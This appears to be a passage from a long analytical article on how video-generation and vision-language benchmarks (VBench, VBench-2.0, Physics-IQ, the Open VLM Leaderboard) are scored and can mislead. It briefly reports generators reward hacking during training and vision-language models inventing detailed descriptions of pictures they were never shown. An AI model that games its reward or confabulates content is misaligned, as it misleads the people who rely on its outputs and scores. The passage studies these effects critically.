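The semantic score accounts for 0.89 points of the gap, which is nearly all of it. The scene score made the largest difference, as it did when the VBench team rewrote the prompts for Wan2.2. The developers may also have rewritten their prompts, but the table doesn't show whether they did.

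Other settings may also have differed. *CoRe* (2026), which trains the same Wan model, specifies the resolution, the number of frames, the number of refinement steps, how strongly the prompt steers the output, and the random seed. A leaderboard entry lists none of these. The model itself may also have differed slightly. *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?* (2026), which uses VBench scores for seven video models, warns that published names don't guarantee identical versions or generation pipelines.

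The higher score for developers' videos doesn't prove gaming, because developers know which settings suit their model and outsiders may run it badly. The problem is that an entry's score depends on how skilfully the model was run as well as on the model itself. The developers run it for a Silver entry, and the VBench team runs it for a Gold entry.

### Turning up the motion

The largest gap is between the two Open-Sora-2.0 entries, both made from the developers' videos. The first scores 81.71 and the second, dated 17 days later, scores 84.34. They rank 39th and 11th in the July 2026 table.

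Dynamic degree rose from 20.74% to 71.39%. Given its weight within the quality score (0.5 of 6.5) and that score's share of the total (0.8), the extra motion was worth

$$50.65 \times \frac{0.5}{6.5} \times 0.8 = 3.12 \text{ points}$$

Smoothness fell from 99.49% to 98.69%, which lowered the total by 0.34 points, and subject consistency fell from 98.75% to 97.71%, which lowered it by 0.15. The remaining changes were tiny. The net gain is 2.63 points, which equals the difference between the two totals.

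The model probably didn't change. Ten of the sixteen scores are identical to two decimal places, which would be very unlikely if the team had generated a full new set of videos. The six scores that changed come from two of VBench's eleven prompt sets. One set supplies subject consistency, smoothness and dynamic degree, and the other supplies aesthetic quality, imaging quality and overall consistency. The developers seem to have replaced the videos for those two sets and kept the rest.

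They also had an easy way to get more motion. *Open-Sora 2.0* explains that the model trains on captions ending with a motion score, which measures how much the clip moves. Users can raise or lower this score to control the movement in a new video. The report doesn't give the motion score used for either entry, so this is the most likely explanation, not an established one. The report also puts the model 0.69 points behind OpenAI's Sora on VBench, which implies a total of about 83.6, a third score for the same model name.

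The Open-Sora developers also attribute their lead over other open models to starting from a still image. By default, their system makes the image with FLUX, a separate image generator, and then animates it. Many of VBench's tests evaluate individual frames, so a strong image generator should help with them.

High motion is common at the top of the table. All seven entries above Veo 3 have a dynamic degree above 91%, compared with 72.43% for Veo 3. The highest dynamic degree among Gold entries with totals above 80 is 82.64%. If Veo 3 matched the top seven's average dynamic degree (94.4%) and nothing else changed, its total would rise by 1.35 points to 86.41, moving it from eighth place to fifth. It would probably lose some of that gain to lower smoothness and consistency, as the Wan and Open-Sora videos did.

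A model whose videos contain more movement can be better, particularly if its rivals produce near-stills. But dynamic degree doesn't measure whether the movement suits the prompt. *VMBench* (2025), a benchmark devoted to motion, argues that existing motion metrics don't fully match human perception.

### Choosing the best videos

A developer could generate more videos per prompt than VBench requires and submit only the best ones. Nothing in the table shows that anyone has done this, but two studies give an idea of how much it could help.

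*VideoScore2* (2025) used a judge model to pick the best of several videos for each prompt. Compared with picking at random from the same generator's videos, this raised the average of five VBench dimensions by 0.22 points (LaVie) to 1.48 points (ZeroScope). The five dimensions don't include dynamic degree, so part of the gain may come from choosing videos with less motion.

*FIRM-Video* (2026) went further and tailored the selection to each VBench dimension, using a judge to rank eight candidates on the most relevant quality. Three generators' total scores were 0.27, 1.01 and 0.66 points higher than with the next best selection method. A developer could do the same, because VBench mostly tests its dimensions on separate prompts. These gains are similar in size to the difference between the two Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B entries.

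### Training for higher scores

Developers can also train a generator to score well. They usually score its output during training with a reward model, which predicts how people would rate a video. This risks reward hacking, in which the generator learns to raise its reward-model score without making better videos.

*RewardVerse* (2026) trained Wan2.2-A14B in this way to improve visual quality, once with an existing reward model called VideoReward and once with its own.

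| VBench measure | Before training | VideoReward | RewardVerse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imaging quality | 64.0% | 64.8% | 65.3% |
| Human action | 90.0% | 80.0% | 95.0% |
| Average of six quality dimensions | 80.8% | 80.4% | 80.9% |
| Average of three text-matching dimensions | 42.8% | 39.2% | 44.6% |

Both reward models raised imaging quality, the dimension closest to what they rewarded. With VideoReward the other scores fell, so the generator improved on its target but followed the prompt less well. The human action scores are all multiples of 5%, which suggests few test videos, so the size of the drop in human action is uncertain. Because VBench scores each dimension separately, it showed a loss that the reward didn't measure.

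The table also illustrates how hard it is to compare scores from different settings. Before any training, Wan2.2-A14B scored 64.0% for imaging quality in this study, but it scores about 71.7% on the leaderboard, with or without rewritten prompts. That difference is six times the gain from training with the new reward model.

Training on a reward can also produce real improvement. *MJ-VIDEO* (2025) trained VideoCrafter2, an open generator, with two different reward models and tested the resulting versions with VBench and human raters, who judged videos for 1,000 prompts. The version trained with the study's own reward model did best on most VBench measures and most human ratings.

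These experiments used learned reward models rather than VBench's own detectors, so they don't show how much optimizing directly for the VBench total could raise it. *CoRe*, which tries to prevent reward hacking, uses VBench and VBench-2.0 to measure video quality. That check would miss any flaw that the reward model and the benchmarks share, such as a preference for pretty but nearly still frames.

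### Human judgments of recent models

Inbasekar and colleagues also ran VBench on the videos from their voting study. They could use only the six quality dimensions that accept any prompt, so this tested part of the quality score, not the total. VBench ordered 11 of the 15 pairs of models as the voters did, compared with an average of 7.5 expected from guessing. With only six models, the correlation between the two rankings (0.60) was not statistically significant.

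Two of the four errors involve models whose voter ratings were too close to separate. The other two are more serious, because voters clearly preferred Kling v2.6 Pro to both Hunyuan v1.5 and Wan v2.2 A14B, while VBench placed it below both. Dynamic degree decided both cases. Kling passed that test on 45 of 50 videos, Wan on 48 and Hunyuan on 49. On the other five dimensions combined, Kling scored higher than Wan and very slightly higher than Hunyuan. All six models scored within about three percentage points of each other on stability and smoothness, so a few extra moving clips could change the order.

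The detectors can also react to a video's style when they are supposed to check its content. For *CodingVBench* (2026), the language models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote code that drew videos for the same 120 prompts. People judged 95.8% of Astra's videos and 96.6% of Opus's to be complete, while VBench accepted 87.5% and 59.2%. Opus drew more simply, and VBench rejected 40.0% of its videos that people had accepted. VBench's aesthetic predictor also often disagreed with viewers about which of two videos looked better. VBench wasn't built to score drawings made with code, so these error rates won't carry over to ordinary generators, but a model with a plain or unusual style may well be at a disadvantage.

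Huang and colleagues say VBench's results are "well aligned with human perceptions", based on their study of four early models. They present the certification labels as a way to keep comparisons fair and reproducible, and they have published the videos their team generated so that others can check the scores. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the benchmark's limits in *VBench-2.0*, writing that attractive frames, stability and basic agreement with the prompt mainly represent "superficial faithfulness", meaning that a video looks convincing whether or not it follows the principles of the real world. They created a second benchmark with different tests to address this.

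## VBench-2.0: scoring physics, anatomy and plot

By early 2025, leading video generators were nearing the maximum score on many of VBench's dimensions, but their clips still contained obvious errors, such as people biting into hamburgers that stayed whole or moving their legs without getting anywhere. Zheng and colleagues built VBench-2.0 to test what they call "intrinsic faithfulness", meaning that a video should obey physical laws, show anatomically possible bodies and tell the requested story, as well as look good. They recommend using it alongside VBench, because a model can do well on one and badly on the other.

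### Five groups, eighteen dimensions

| Group | Dimension | What the video has to do | Scoring tool | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human fidelity | Anatomy | Show bodies, hands and faces without deformities | Trained detectors | 6.7% |
| | Clothes | Keep a person's outfit the same | Judge model | 6.7% |
| | Identity | Keep a person's face the same | Face recognition | 6.7% |
| Creativity | Diversity | Vary across 20 videos from one prompt | Image features | 10% |
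| | Composition | Combine things never seen together, such as two species | Judge model | 10% |
| Controllability | Dynamic spatial relationship | Move an animal from one side of an object to another | Judge model | 2.9% |
| | Dynamic attribute | Change a color, size, material or brightness | Judge model | 2.9% |
| | Motion order | Show two actions in the right order | Captions | 2.9% |
| | Human interaction | Show two people in contact, such as shaking hands | Captions | 2.9% |
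| | Complex landscape | Follow a long description of changing scenery | Captions | 2.9% |
| | Complex plot | Tell a story in four or five parts | Captions | 2.9% |
| | Camera motion | Carry out one of nine camera instructions | Point tracking | 2.9% |
| Physics | Mechanics | Respect gravity, buoyancy, friction and so on | Judge model | 5% |
| | Material | Show color mixing, burning or dissolving correctly | Judge model | 5% |
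| | Thermotics | Melt, boil or freeze things at the right temperature | Judge model | 5% |
| | Multi-view consistency | Keep shapes stable as the camera moves | Point matching | 5% |
| Commonsense | Motion rationality | Give actions their real effects | Judge model | 10% |
| | Instance preservation | Keep the number of objects constant | Object detector | 10% |

Each group's score is the plain average of its dimensions, and the total is the plain average of the five groups, so a dimension counts for more in a group with fewer dimensions. Diversity has ten prompts and makes up 10% of the total. Complex plot has about 70 prompts, as most dimensions do, and makes up 2.9% of the total.

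### Mechanics: questions for a judge model

Twelve of the eighteen dimensions rely on LLaVA-Video-7B, an open vision-language model that accepts video. For mechanics, material and thermotics, before any video is generated, OpenAI's language model GPT-4o turns each prompt into a description of what a viewer should see. Zheng and colleagues found that VLMs of the time did not understand terms like "microgravity", so GPT-4o describes a liquid in space only as floating and forming blobs. The same descriptions are used for every generator.

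LLaVA-Video-7B first answers a question about the starting situation, such as whether the scene is in space. If the answer is no, the video is not counted, so water bubbling in a swimming pool can't pass as water in orbit. If the answer is yes, the model answers a yes/no question about the expected result. For dry ice at −90°C, which is too cold to turn into gas, the question is whether the ice stays solid and keeps its shape.

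The filter makes a pass more meaningful, but it also means each generator's score covers a different set of videos. A generator loses no points for failing to set up a difficult scene.

VBench-2.0 uses a different procedure to score plot. LLaVA-Video-7B writes a numbered list of what happens in the video. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a text-only language model, then checks the list for the parts of the requested plot in order and stops at the first one it can't find. A video that shows parts one, three and four of a four-part story gets credit only for part one.

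### Anatomy: a trained detector

For human anatomy, Zheng and colleagues trained three image classifiers to recognize deformed bodies, hands and faces. The training set had about 150,000 cropped images, some from roughly 1,000 real videos of people moving and some from roughly 1,000 generated videos, which annotators labeled by hand. More examples of deformities came from an existing dataset.

Scoring a new video starts with an object detector, which finds every person and then their hands and face. A person counts as abnormal if any of the three classifiers detects a fault, and the score is the share of people counted as normal. The generated videos used to train the classifiers came from the CogVideo and HunyuanVideo families, both on the leaderboard, so the classifiers may be worse at spotting faults typical of other generators or the subtler faults of newer ones.

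### Multi-view consistency: matching points

A building should keep its shape as the camera moves past it. No 3D model of a generated building exists to compare it with, so VBench-2.0 uses two indirect measurements. The program RAFT estimates how fast the picture moves, and standard geometry software finds distinctive points, such as corners, and counts how many it can match between frames. When the camera moves faster, the software compares frames that are closer together. Zheng and colleagues chose 750 matches and a movement score of 10 as the upper limits, and they multiply the two results:

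$$\text{Score} = \min\left(\frac{\text{matches}}{750},\,1\right) \times \min\left(\frac{\text{movement}}{10},\,1\right)$$

VBench-2.0 discards videos with a movement score below 5, because a nearly still picture gives an abnormally high number of matches. Among the remaining videos, faster movement still raises the score considerably. A video with 600 matches scores 0.80 if its movement is 10 and 0.40 if its movement is 5. A slow, geometrically perfect shot can therefore score lower than a fast one with visible errors.

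### Replacing a judge

LLaVA-Video-7B and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct both date from 2024, and much stronger models now exist. If the maintainers replaced either model, they would have to re-score the stored videos before new scores could be compared with old ones. VBench links to the videos for eight of the twelve entries in its July 2026 table. Anyone re-scoring the other four would need to get the videos from the teams that made them.

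Some scores have already changed without any announced change of judge. The VBench-2.0 paper and the July table both list HunyuanVideo, CogVideoX-1.5, Sora and Kling 1.6, and the four models' scores are identical on thirteen of the eighteen dimensions. Scores on the four dimensions that depend on captions differ by up to 3.1 points, which could come from a rerun or a new software version. Instance preservation scores rose much more, from 76.10% to 92.40% for Kling and from 74.60% to 94.15% for Sora, which put Sora ahead of Kling on that dimension. The increase adds 1.6 points to Kling's total. The scoring rule for instance preservation probably changed.

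*MSBench* (2026), a benchmark for videos made of several shots, tested the effect of changing the judge by re-scoring its four judge-dependent measures with a second VLM from a different company. Only Veo 3.1 and Sora 2 Pro, which were 0.04 points apart, swapped places in the overall ranking. But the two judges' scores agreed least on physical plausibility, which was also the measure that matched human ratings worst. A new judge would therefore probably affect VBench-2.0's physics scores more than most of its other scores.

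### Agreement with people

Zheng and colleagues checked their scores much as Huang and colleagues had for VBench. Eighteen annotators spent 284 hours in total comparing pairs of videos from the four models, one dimension at a time. For diversity, they compared sets of 20 videos. Reviewers rechecked 20% of the answers and required 95% of those to be right.

For the nine dimensions covering human fidelity, creativity and physics, the reported correlations between win ratios from VBench-2.0 and those from human judgments range from 81.7% to 99.5%. As in the VBench study, these are Pearson correlations labeled as Spearman, each based on only four models. VBench-2.0 and people rank the models in the same order on three of the nine (material, thermotics and multi-view consistency). On anatomy, as on temporal style in VBench, most of the correlation comes from one very weak model.

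| Model | Anatomy win ratio, VBench-2.0 | Anatomy win ratio, people |
|---|---|---|
| HunyuanVideo | 67.7% | 58.7% |
| Sora | 60.1% | 69.7% |
| Kling 1.6 | 59.1% | 66.4% |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | 13.1% | 5.3% |

The reported correlation is 95.5%, but the rank correlation is 0.4. People preferred Sora and Kling to HunyuanVideo, while the detectors scored HunyuanVideo above both. The study provides no evidence that the detectors can rank good models, although it is good evidence that they can identify a very bad one.

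People saw almost no difference between the models on mechanics, as with color in VBench. The human win ratios range only from 48.8% to 51.2%, while VBench-2.0's range from 43.5% to 57.6%, so the 93.6% correlation is weak evidence that the benchmark matches human judgment on this dimension.

### The July 2026 table

The VBench-2.0 table lists twelve models. These are the top four and the last.

| Model | Scored by | Total | Human fidelity | Creativity | Controllability | Physics | Commonsense |
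|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3 | VBench team | 66.72 | 86.88 | 60.85 | 47.04 | 69.35 | 69.48 |
| JT-CV | Developers | 64.60 | 83.53 | 51.80 | 45.47 | 75.23 | 66.94 |
| ABot-World v0.1 | Developers | 64.47 | 85.36 | 55.29 | 44.13 | 64.61 | 72.93 |
| Vidu Q1 | VBench team | 62.70 | 81.24 | 56.54 | 38.13 | 71.63 | 65.98 |
| CogVideoX-1.5 | VBench team | 53.35 | 72.14 | 43.65 | 29.57 | 63.23 | 58.18 |

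The developers of JT-CV and ABot-World generated and scored their own videos, so neither entry has a certification label. Seedance 1.0 Pro, a ByteDance model that a group called Joyme Team ran and scored, also lacks one. The two self-scored entries are the only ones from 2026, and the VBench team's own latest test, of Veo 3, dates from September 2025, so the table is a poor guide to the best current generators.

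JT-CV leads Veo 3 on physics by almost six points, but only because of multi-view consistency, where it scores 76.78% and Veo 3 scores 35.95%. Veo 3 is ahead on mechanics, material and thermotics, averaging 80.5% across the three to JT-CV's 74.7%. Since the multi-view score depends on camera speed as well as geometry, Veo 3's low result may partly reflect slower camera movement.

Veo 3 has the best complex plot score of the twelve, at 21.87%, or about one part of a four- or five-part story. Zheng and colleagues point out that generators typically produced a single shot of under ten seconds, which is too short for a story with several scenes. Scoring also stops at the first missing part, which lowers the scores further.

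CogVideoX-1.5 comes last overall but scores 80.80% on mechanics, just behind Veo 3's 81.82%. Prompt rewriting may explain this. Zheng and colleagues had a language model expand the prompts for three of the four models they first tested, leaving out Sora because the rewriting didn't help it. The three did better than Sora on mechanics. They suggest that a well-written prompt can lead a generator to a physically plausible result even if the generator hasn't learned the physics. In that case, the correct physics comes from the language model's description of what should happen.

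### A comparison with filmed experiments

A stricter test is to film a real experiment, show a generator the beginning and compare its continuation with what happened. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced such a benchmark, Physics-IQ. The researchers staged 66 experiments and filmed each twice with three fixed cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. In one experiment, a row of dominoes falls until it reaches a rubber duck standing in a gap in the row.

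The generator receives the first three seconds of video, or only the last frame of that clip if it accepts only a still image. Most models also get a text description of the scene that doesn't reveal the outcome. Each model then generates the next five seconds. Three of the four metrics measure how much the areas of movement in the real and generated videos overlap, taking account of place, timing or amount of movement. If the real movement covers 100 squares of a grid and the generated movement covers 80, with 60 in common, the overlap is 60 out of the 120 squares covered by either, or 0.5. The fourth metric compares the pixels directly. Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so Motamed and colleagues set the difference between real takes as a score of 100.

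The best of eight models, VideoPoet, scored 29.5. Sora scored lowest, at 10.0, even though its videos were the hardest for a judge model to tell from real ones. Motamed and colleagues found no significant correlation between realism and the physics score. Eight models are too few to rule out a correlation, but Sora's result shows that realistic-looking videos can still score low on physics.

Motamed and colleagues note that Sora often cut to another shot despite instructions to keep the camera still, which the metrics penalize heavily. They expected its score to improve substantially if it followed those instructions, so the result doesn't show that Sora was worst at physics.

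A later audit supports this concern. For *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) checked the 198 test videos, with two of the original authors as advisers. They found unclear prompts for 69 videos and irrelevant movement, such as the apparatus moving, in 59. They rewrote the prompts, removed the irrelevant movement and changed the scoring formula so that every video counts equally. They tested six newer models on both versions.

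| Model | Original Physics-IQ | Verified version |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

Wan 2.2 fell from first to third, and P-Video from fourth to last. The new formula did not change the ranking, so the changes came from the prompts and the cleaned-up videos. With better prompts alone, Sora 2's original score doubled to 25.3, largely because its videos had less camera movement. Still, no model got much more than a third of the way to the level of a second real take, so the main finding of the first study holds.

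The date of the test mattered even more for Sora 2. In a single run with the original prompts in October 2025, it scored 42.8, which would have put it first. It scored 13.5 on the same test in December and 12.7 the following April, so a commercial service can evidently change a great deal under the same name. Rädsch and colleagues confirmed the drop but don't explain it.

Physics-IQ has limits that better prompts can't remove. It treats the filmed outcome as the only correct one, so a ball that bounces in a different but possible direction loses points. It also doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved. *PVBench* (2026) calls VBench-2.0's physics checks coarse and notes that Physics-IQ's metrics are only proxies for physical quantities. It instead measures such quantities in the video and checks them against physical laws.

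Physics-IQ and VBench-2.0 share too few tested models for a useful comparison of their rankings, but their designs differ. Physics-IQ withholds the outcome, so a generator has to predict it, whereas VBench-2.0 allows a language model to describe the outcome in the prompt. A high VBench-2.0 physics score is therefore evidence that a generator can show a described event, but much weaker evidence that it could have predicted the event.

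Generators often fail to show the described physics too. *PhysicsLENS* (Milkey, Sagar and colleagues, 2026) gave four of them a picture and a prompt stating a property that the picture doesn't show, for example that the tea in an ordinary teapot is as thick as molasses. Annotators rated 47 of the 119 videos as physically plausible, but 34 of those 47 didn't reflect the stated property. In all four generators' videos, the thick tea poured as if it were thin. MAGI produced 21 of those 34 videos, often showing a robot that hardly moved. Among the other three generators' videos, 13 of the 26 rated plausible didn't reflect the stated property.

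## The Open VLM Leaderboard: averaging tests of picture understanding

The Open VLM Leaderboard ranks vision-language models by their average score on eight benchmarks, most of which have an answer key. OpenCompass, an evaluation project from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, runs the board with its own open-source toolkit, VLMEvalKit. OpenCompass' *OpenVLM Leaderboard* accepts only open models and commercial models that the public can use. To enter a model, a developer adds it to the toolkit, and OpenCompass helps run the tests. A model missing any of the eight results gets no average.

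### From a reply to a score

*VLMEvalKit* (Duan, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes a toolkit that stores each benchmark as a file with one question per line, together with the picture, the options and the correct answer. The toolkit turns each line into a prompt, which by default contains the question, the lettered options and a request to select the correct one. The model being tested replies in free text. The toolkit uses a simple rule to search the reply for the letter or wording of an option. If it finds none, a language model picks the option closest in meaning to the reply. The toolkit then compares the selected options with the correct answers to calculate the tested model's accuracy.

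Liu, Duan and colleagues (2023) measured how much using GPT-4 to read difficult replies affects results on their benchmark, *MMBench*.

| Model | Replies the rule could read | Accuracy, rule only | Accuracy, rule and GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VisualGLM-6B | 64.8% | 39.9% | 63.1% |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 77.4% | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| GPT-4V | 91.8% | 81.5% | 85.1% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 97.5% | 81.8% | 82.6% |

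VisualGLM's score rose by 23 points for the same answers. Gemini led GPT-4V by 0.3 points under the rule alone but trailed it by 2.5 points once GPT-4 read the remaining replies.

The extractor also makes mistakes. Volunteers read about 420 replies that the rule could not handle, and GPT-4 chose the same option as they did in 91.5% of cases. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is listed in the leaderboard's settings as the extractor for two of the eight benchmarks, agreed with them in about 85%. These mistakes have a limited effect on scores because most replies never reach the extractor. If 8% of a model's replies go to the extractor, as with GPT-4V, a 15% error rate would affect about 1.2% of its results.

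The rule also changed in August 2025, when the developers began sending more replies to the language model. This slightly raised multiple-choice scores, according to VLMEvalKit's *A Toolkit for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models*. Unless OpenCompass re-scored the older entries, they are at a small disadvantage. The toolkit also saved replies in a spreadsheet format that allows 32,767 characters per cell, so it could cut off a reasoning model's very long reply before the final answer. Since September 2025 users have been able to choose another file format and to separate the reasoning from the answer before scoring, but both options are off by default.

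### One question, asked four times

MMBench has a stricter way of scoring multiple-choice questions, which Liu and colleagues call CircularEval. The model gets credit for a question only if it answers correctly each time the options are reordered. In one of their examples, the model is shown a picture of four apples and asked how many there are. The options are (A) four, (B) three, (C) two and (D) one, and the model correctly answers A. The toolkit then moves every option up one place, with the first going to the end, and asks again. "Four" is now D, and the model answers D. On the third pass "four" is C, but the model answers B, which now means one apple. It is right again on the fourth pass, but it gets no credit for the question because of the one wrong answer.

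CircularEval is meant to stop models from gaining points by guessing or by favoring a particular letter. A model that guesses at random on four options passes all four rounds 0.4% of the time, and one that always answers A never does. When Liu and colleagues switched from one pass to CircularEval, OpenFlamingo v2's score fell from 36.7% to 2.6%.

Good models lose points too, with GPT-4V falling from 85.1% to 74.3%. If a model is right 90% of the time on each pass and its errors are independent, it passes all four only 66% of the time, so an MMBench score is not the share of correct answers. The method also widens the gaps between models. The larger LLaVA-1.5 model's lead over the smaller one grew from 2.1 to 4.7 points. Some of that increase is arithmetic, since requiring four successes in a row magnifies small differences near the top.

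Refusals count as errors. GPT-4V declined to answer 1.8% of the time, mostly when asked to identify a celebrity. Liu and colleagues calculated that answering those questions would have raised its score to at most 76.2%.

### The eight benchmarks

The last column shows the range of scores among the top ten models in Duan and colleagues' overall table on September 17, 2025.

| Benchmark | Skill | Format | Top ten |
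|---|---|---|---|
| MMBench v1.1 | General perception and reasoning, in English and Chinese | Multiple choice, options rotated | 86.2–88.3 |
| MMStar | Mixed skills, on questions selected to need the picture | 1,500 multiple-choice questions | 72.6–82.1 |
| MMMU | College-level subjects | About 900 questions, mostly multiple choice | 62.4–81.8 |
| MathVista | Mathematics with figures | 1,000 questions | 72.8–82.8 |
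| HallusionBench | Resisting illusions and false assumptions | Yes/no questions on pairs of pictures | 58.4–67.1 |
| AI2D | School science diagrams | Multiple choice | 86.1–90.2 |
| OCRBench | Reading text in pictures | Points out of 1,000 | 807–950 |
| MM-Vet | Combining several skills in a free answer | 218 open questions, scored by a judge model | 74.6–89.4 |

Fifty college students collected the questions in *MMMU* (2023) from websites, textbooks and lecture materials. *Sherlock* (2025) describes MM-Vet as covering recognition, reading, knowledge, writing, spatial awareness and mathematics. MM-Vet is the only one of the eight benchmarks in which a judge model grades free answers. The leaderboard uses a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo as the judge and runs the grading once.

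The board puts every score on a scale from 0 to 100, which in practice means dividing OCRBench points by ten, and takes the unweighted mean. GPT-5's OCRBench score of 807 becomes 80.7, and its eight scores add up to 639.0, for an average of 79.9. SenseNova-V6.5-Pro, a Chinese commercial model, led the table with 82.2. Its entire lead over GPT-5 came from OCRBench and MM-Vet, where it was 7.8 and 11.8 points ahead. On the other six benchmarks, SenseNova averaged 80.0 and GPT-5 averaged 80.1.

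Dividing by ten gives the tests a common range, but the same score can still mean different things on different tests. Unlike VBench, the Open VLM Leaderboard doesn't adjust for the score a useless model would get. Random answers would score close to zero on MMBench, about 18% on MathVista and about 25% on MMStar.

HallusionBench is even harder to compare with the rest. One of its items pairs a picture of two orange circles of the same size with an altered copy in which the right circle is larger. The three questions about each picture are whether the right circle is the same size as the left one, whether it is larger and whether it is smaller. The correct answers are yes, no, no for the original and no, yes, no for the copy. A model that ignores the pictures and answers yes, no, no both times gets four of six answers right (67%). But it gets only one of the three questions right for both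 pictures (33%), and all the questions right for only one of the two pictures (50%). The board reports all three accuracies, which average 50% here. A model with a HallusionBench score in the sixties may therefore have answered a much higher share of the questions correctly.

Some conversions make a test easier. In MMMU's development and validation sets, 62 of the 1,050 questions are open. The toolkit turns each of these into a choice between (A) the correct answer and (B) "Other Answers", so a model that always picked A would get all 62 right.

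### Prompts, resolution and software

Two models with the same benchmark score may have been tested with different prompts. Every model gets the same default prompt unless a developer has written a custom one for it. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart*, the Qwen2-VL and InternVL families have extensive custom prompts for different kinds of benchmark. The leaderboard has columns for a model's size and components but not for the prompt used.

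Using one prompt for every model isn't neutral either. *LMMs-Eval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a rival toolkit for standardizing these tests. In its results, Qwen-VL-Chat scored 1.7% on RealWorldQA, a test of everyday scenes, while four other models of the same size scored between 37.4% and 59.3%. A score that far below guessing almost certainly reflects the form of the model's answers rather than its understanding of the pictures. Zhang and colleagues also point out that some researchers ignore the model's reply and take the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, which produces a valid answer even from a model that can't follow instructions. Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method is best, but that a comparison has to use the same one for every model.

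Image resolution can matter even more. *Are We on the Right Way for Evaluating Large Vision-Language Models?* (2024), which introduced MMStar, reports that GPT-4V scored 46.1% at low resolution and 57.1% at high resolution, enough to move it from third to first among the models tested. Its score rose by 18.6 points on fine details and 5.0 on mathematics.

VLMEvalKit's resolution settings can differ from a developer's own. For Qwen's VLMs, the toolkit sets a range of about 1.0 to 12.8 million pixels per picture, while Qwen's official demo uses 0.2 to 1.0 million. According to the toolkit's documentation, more pixels help with tasks such as reading documents. Scores can also change with the versions of the underlying software libraries, and different model families need different versions.

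### Answering without the picture

The MMStar study found in 2024 that several popular tests of picture understanding were too easy to pass without the pictures. Some questions contained their own answer, such as one asking for the shape of a "round dirt circle". Others needed only general knowledge, such as the capital of Nebraska. For 46.2% of the questions in the AI2D test, at least six of eight text-only language models gave the correct answer.

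The study introduced two measures. Let $S_v$ be a VLM's score with pictures, $S_{wv}$ its score without them, and $S_t$ the score of the language model from which developers built it. Then

$$\text{Gain} = S_v - S_{wv}, \qquad \text{Leakage} = \max(0,\; S_{wv} - S_t)$$

Gain is how much the pictures raise the VLM's score. Leakage is meant to detect test questions that the VLM saw during its training on pictures and text, since otherwise that training shouldn't help much when the picture is missing. The most striking case is Sphinx-X-MoE. On MMMU, its language model scored 25.7%, and the VLM scored 43.6% without pictures and 44.8% with them, so its leakage was 17.9 points and its gain was 1.2.

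The next table gives the study's results for five benchmarks in the Open VLM average. The last two columns are averages over 16 VLMs.

| Benchmark | Gemini Pro, text only | Gemini Pro Vision, with pictures | Average gain | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 42.9% | 44.4% | 5.8 | 4.9 |
| AI2D | 59.2% | 68.0% | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| MathVista | 23.3% | 36.0% | 10.8 | 3.0 |
| MMBench | 18.4% | 68.1% | 50.1 | 8.9 |
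| MMStar | 20.6% | 42.6% | 20.0 | 1.9 |

The gain figures are straightforward evidence that these early models' MMMU scores mostly measured something other than sight. The leakage figures are weaker evidence. Qwen-7B, a text model, scored 7.6% on one multiple-choice benchmark where guessing would get 24.3%, so it must often have refused or failed to give a usable answer. A VLM built on it scored 36.1% without pictures, and the study counts the whole 28.5-point difference as leakage, though part of it must come from the VLM giving usable answers more often.

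Zhang and colleagues found more direct evidence of contamination by searching the training data of LLaVA, an open VLM family, for material that also appears in benchmarks. They looked for shared runs of eight words in the text, and converted each picture into a sequence of 32 codes so they could look for shared runs of eight codes. They found exact copies of benchmark pictures, including some from MM-Vet, as well as near-copies and questions with the same structure.

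Newer models also do well without pictures. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro the questions from six benchmarks, three of them medical. They left out the pictures or videos and didn't tell the models. On average the models kept 70–80% of their normal accuracy. They often described the missing picture in detail, which Asadi and colleagues call a mirage. On a separate set of 200 questions about pictures that didn't exist, every model tested did this more than 60% of the time on average.

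The 70–80% figure overstates how much models can answer from the text of the questions alone, because it includes lucky guesses. One of the six benchmarks consists of 430 yes/no questions about medical scans. A model that scored 70% with the scans and guessed at random without them would still score about 50%, or 71% of its original accuracy.

The counts for MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, are easier to interpret. It has 1,730 questions, and Asadi and colleagues used four options for each, so guessing would get about 25% of them right.

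| Model | Without pictures | With pictures | With pictures, 428 remaining questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6% | 81.0% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 47.9% | 76.0% | 67.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6% | 68.0% | 68.2% |

The model with the highest score when shown the pictures had the lowest score without them. For the last column, Asadi and colleagues deleted every question that any of the three models had answered correctly without the picture. This removed 75% of the questions and put Gemini 2.5 Pro just ahead of GPT-5.1.

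Most of the questions deleted this way may have been sound, because if three models guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right on 58% of questions. The filter also tends to keep questions whose wording points to a wrong answer. On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark with five options, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. Asadi and colleagues say the filtered scores are useful only for comparing the models that took part in the filtering. On the filtered MMMU-Pro, the three models correctly answered about 70% of the questions that none of them had answered correctly without the picture, so they clearly do use pictures when the text is not enough.

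How a tester removes the picture affects the result. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the picture was missing and asked it to guess, it did worse on all three benchmarks than when they removed the picture without saying so. On MMMU-Pro it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Benchmark designers often use this kind of instruction to find questions that don't need a picture, so they probably miss some of those questions. Mentioning the benchmark's name raised accuracy, which suggests that the models had learned something about the benchmarks themselves.

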